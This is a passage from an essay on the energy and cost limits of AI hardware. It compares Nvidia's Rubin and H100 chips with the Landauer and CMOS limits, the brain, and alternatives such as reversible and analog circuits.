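That is 25 million times the Landauer limit. For 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the ratio is over 200 million. These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) allows for idle time, cooling and data movement, and assumes about 10^−12 joules per operation for real work in 2026.

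Changing what counts as a computation can make the ratio of energy used to the theoretical minimum almost arbitrarily large. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares the 1.8 joules a model uses per token with the minimum energy needed to erase roughly 12 bits, and gets a ratio of 5 × 10^19. But producing that token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, each involving many switches.

Ho and colleagues worked out what a practical chip would need. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch, so one operation takes at least 30 switches. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. Each switch also needs 10 to 350 times the Landauer energy, because at the limit itself random heat would constantly flip bits. Finally, the chip has to charge its wires, which takes

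energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

The table uses the middle of their ranges.

| What the energy pays for | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| One reliable switch | 1.7 × 10^−19 | 60 |
| All the switches in a 4-bit operation | 5 × 10^−17 | 18,000 |
| The switches and the wires | 2 × 10^−16 | 74,000 |
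| Rubin, including the rest of the data centre | 7.1 × 10^−14 | 25 million |

Working chips cannot use most of the apparent headroom. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100, give or take roughly a factor of five. (They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one.) Rubin would still have to become 130 to 340 times more efficient to reach the limit, depending on the precision and on whether the whole data centre is counted.

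They called the estimate a first pass and do not seem to have revised it. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites it to support a minimum of about 10^−13 joules per operation, which is nearly 500 times the estimate itself. Rubin's 4-bit operations already use less energy than that minimum.

If efficiency keeps growing 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement will take about 16 years, and an error of a factor of five in the estimated limit would move that date by only five years. Improving transistors alone, at TSMC's current pace, would take roughly half a century. A 200-fold gain is not very large for AI developers, because training compute has been growing fivefold a year and at that rate grows 200-fold in a little over three years. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 200-fold increase in compute would remove 23% of the reducible loss.

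### Moving data

A processor keeps the data it needs most in SRAM, fast memory on the same piece of silicon. SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. The memory cell in one version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process takes up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in its 5-nanometre process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that the cell is the same size at 2 nanometres. TSMC still raised density by 10%, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, by giving less space to the surrounding circuitry.

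At that density, storing a trillion 4-bit parameters would take about 130 chips the size of an H100, each containing only memory. Developers therefore usually keep large models in separate memory chips next to the processor, and the connection between them becomes the bottleneck.

Rubin's memory can deliver 19.2 trillion bytes a second, or 38 trillion 4-bit numbers. The processor can do 35,000 trillion operations a second, so it has to do about 900 operations with each number to run at full capacity. When a model writes a token for a single user, it uses each parameter in only one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies avoid this by serving hundreds of users together.

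The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed is widening. Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, but its memory is only 2.4 times as fast (or 2.75 times, according to a higher figure from Tom's Hardware).

Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues collected estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from separate memory uses about 5. Reading a 16-bit number thus takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. At 5 picojoules a bit, Rubin's memory would draw about 770 watts at full speed, at least a third of the chip's power, though its newer memory probably needs less.

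The nearest barrier is the wiring in chips. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, which has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for well over a decade. The industry roadmap shows no improvement over the next 15 years. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance faster than it lowers its capacitance, so signals slow down. By one estimate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), wires already account for up to half of the energy digital chips use.

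### Cost per chip

Chips are getting more expensive, but their performance is rising faster. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and does about 200 times as much work. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI found the same average pace for all AI chips sold since 2023, but performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

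Lower precision does not explain all of this. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision scores the same.

A chip's price also includes profit. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while the GB300 offers 2.3 times, but Google pays only what its own chips cost to make. Tougher competition could therefore lower prices without any technical progress, though only once. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that, for now, Nvidia's costs are rising and the company has changed its pricing strategy in response.

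In the long run, the price of electricity limits how cheap computing can get, because even free chips would need power. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000, so cheaper chips can still save buyers a lot. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for as many operations as xAI used to train Grok 4 would cost about $1 million on Rubin chips running at full speed with 4-bit numbers. At the estimated CMOS limit, it would cost about $3,000, and only cheaper electricity could lower that further.

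### Cannell's frontier of trade-offs

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, thinks people expect too much from these gaps. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written when GPT-4 was one of the largest models, he argues that engineers in a young field can often improve one thing without making anything else worse. In a mature field they have used up those improvements, so every gain makes something else worse. For example, a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Economists call the set of designs with no such improvements left a Pareto frontier, and Cannell thinks advanced chips are approaching theirs.

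Cannell makes a similar argument about the brain, disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that it is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows and that far more efficient minds must therefore be possible. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations (signals passed between neurons) a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10^−19 joules, roughly the energy needed for a single reliable transistor switch. A synapse does much more than switch, so no ordinary chip could do its work with that little energy. In Cannell's view, the brain's distance from the thermodynamic limit doesn't make it inefficient, just as being slower than light doesn't make a car inefficient.

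Cannell's argument is a good answer to Yudkowsky's number, but it still leaves room for chips to become more efficient. Cannell treats one synaptic operation as worth about 100 chip operations, which gives the brain the equivalent of 10^15 chip operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS efficiency is nearly five times that figure and about 340 times Rubin's efficiency.

How today's chips compare with the brain depends mostly on how one counts operations. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, and finds that most of 170 AI chips fall short of even the lower figure. Rubin, at 14 trillion, is in the middle of that range. Sharma estimates 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion for the brain, which would make it about 3.5 to 360 times as efficient as Rubin.

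Estimates of how close chips are to their limit have a similar problem. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and uses 700 watts. If half the transistors switch in each cycle, each switch uses about 10^−17 joules, including the energy used in the wires. If only a tenth switch, each switch uses five times as much energy, and the room for improvement is five times as large.

The trade-off also matters less when more power is available. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a data centre can use thousands of times as much power to get an answer sooner. Cannell was mainly arguing against a sudden takeoff within hours or days, and he said an AI could not quickly get enough chips because the world had fewer than a million good ones. The Colossus 2 site alone now exceeds that number. This growth took years, as he would have expected, but it shows that a limit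 on each chip does not impose the same limit on total computing power.

### Where the gains come from now

Using Sharma's figure of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for a Rubin chip, Rubin does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100 did four years earlier. At 40% a year, the gain would have been nearly fourfold. But Rubin runs almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who can switch from one to the other gets 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule. (Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for low precision, so the 16-bit comparison is a little unfair.)

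Lower precision is clearly a one-off gain. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two, after which there is nothing left to cut. A multiplying circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so each halving of the bits could save up to three-quarters of the energy, but it is hard to keep the model accurate.

The gains from specialised circuits are also limited, because engineers can eliminate the waste of general-purpose hardware only once. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared running AI on such hardware to using a nuclear power station to light a giant torch and pointing it at solar panels. He expected the main sources of progress in machine learning to stagnate within about ten years, a period that runs until about 2033.

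Specialisation may offer roughly another tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is still ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need. Removing the excess would make a chip cheaper to run but less flexible, which is a risk when model designs may change before the chip is ready.

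Much of the recent improvement comes from keeping the arithmetic circuits supplied with data. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient as its predecessor's, yet Nvidia says Rubin systems can produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt. Even if that is a best case, faster memory and better connections probably explain most of the difference. This gain, too, will end once the circuits are always busy.

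Packaging helps by putting processors and memory closer together. TSMC's current packages have 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. The company plans to make packages with 14 times that area in 2028, holding about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it expects a system with 40 times the printable area, which is close to a whole silicon wafer. Larger packages also need more power and cooling, and the time signals take to cross them starts to matter, since light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100.

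Optical links carry data as light between racks of chips. TSMC is moving the optical parts from the circuit board into the chip package, which it says doubles their power efficiency and cuts delays tenfold. Engineers can improve these links further, but each improvement saves a smaller share of a data centre's total power.

AI could help engineers find better layouts and remove wasted circuitry, but it can't change the physics of wires or leaking transistors. Designing chips faster also wouldn't bring better transistors much sooner, because TSMC plans to introduce a new process for AI chips only every two years. The more lasting benefit may be a better match between chips and models. According to an analysis that Brian quotes, Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPU v4 could not have been designed with large language models in mind. If AI shortened the design process, engineers could adapt their chips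 each time models changed, though they would mostly be recovering efficiency lost to the mismatch.

### Ways past the limit

The CMOS limit applies to digital chips that lose energy every time a transistor switches. Reversible circuits recover most of that energy by charging and discharging slowly. In the ideal case, a circuit that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. But a buyer would then need ten chips to do the work of one, which at H100 prices means spending an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible circuits are also larger, more sensitive to noise and harder to synchronise, according to Cannell. They would become attractive only if chips got far cheaper relative to power.

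Analog chips represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages. Passing a current through a resistor performs a multiplication, and joining two wires adds their currents, so a grid of adjustable resistors can do much of a neural network's arithmetic where it stores the parameters. This avoids a lot of data movement, but analog circuits are noisy, and converting their results back into digital form takes energy. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that exploit physical effects that digital designers work hard to suppress.

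Any alternative has to beat digital chips that are still improving. *Predictive first-principles simulations* sets a target for new kinds of device of 1 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation, which is 100 to 10,000 times below its figure for today's systems. Rubin's 4-bit operations already use about 71 femtojoules each at full speed, and the estimated CMOS limit is 0.2 femtojoules. *More than MACs* makes the case for brain-inspired chips, but it accepts that the gap in energy per operation is closing and argues that these chips should concentrate on other problems.

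At the end of 2026, developers still train and run leading models on digital chips. Nvidia took in $20 billion from its Rubin chip and the systems built around it in their first quarter of large-scale sales.
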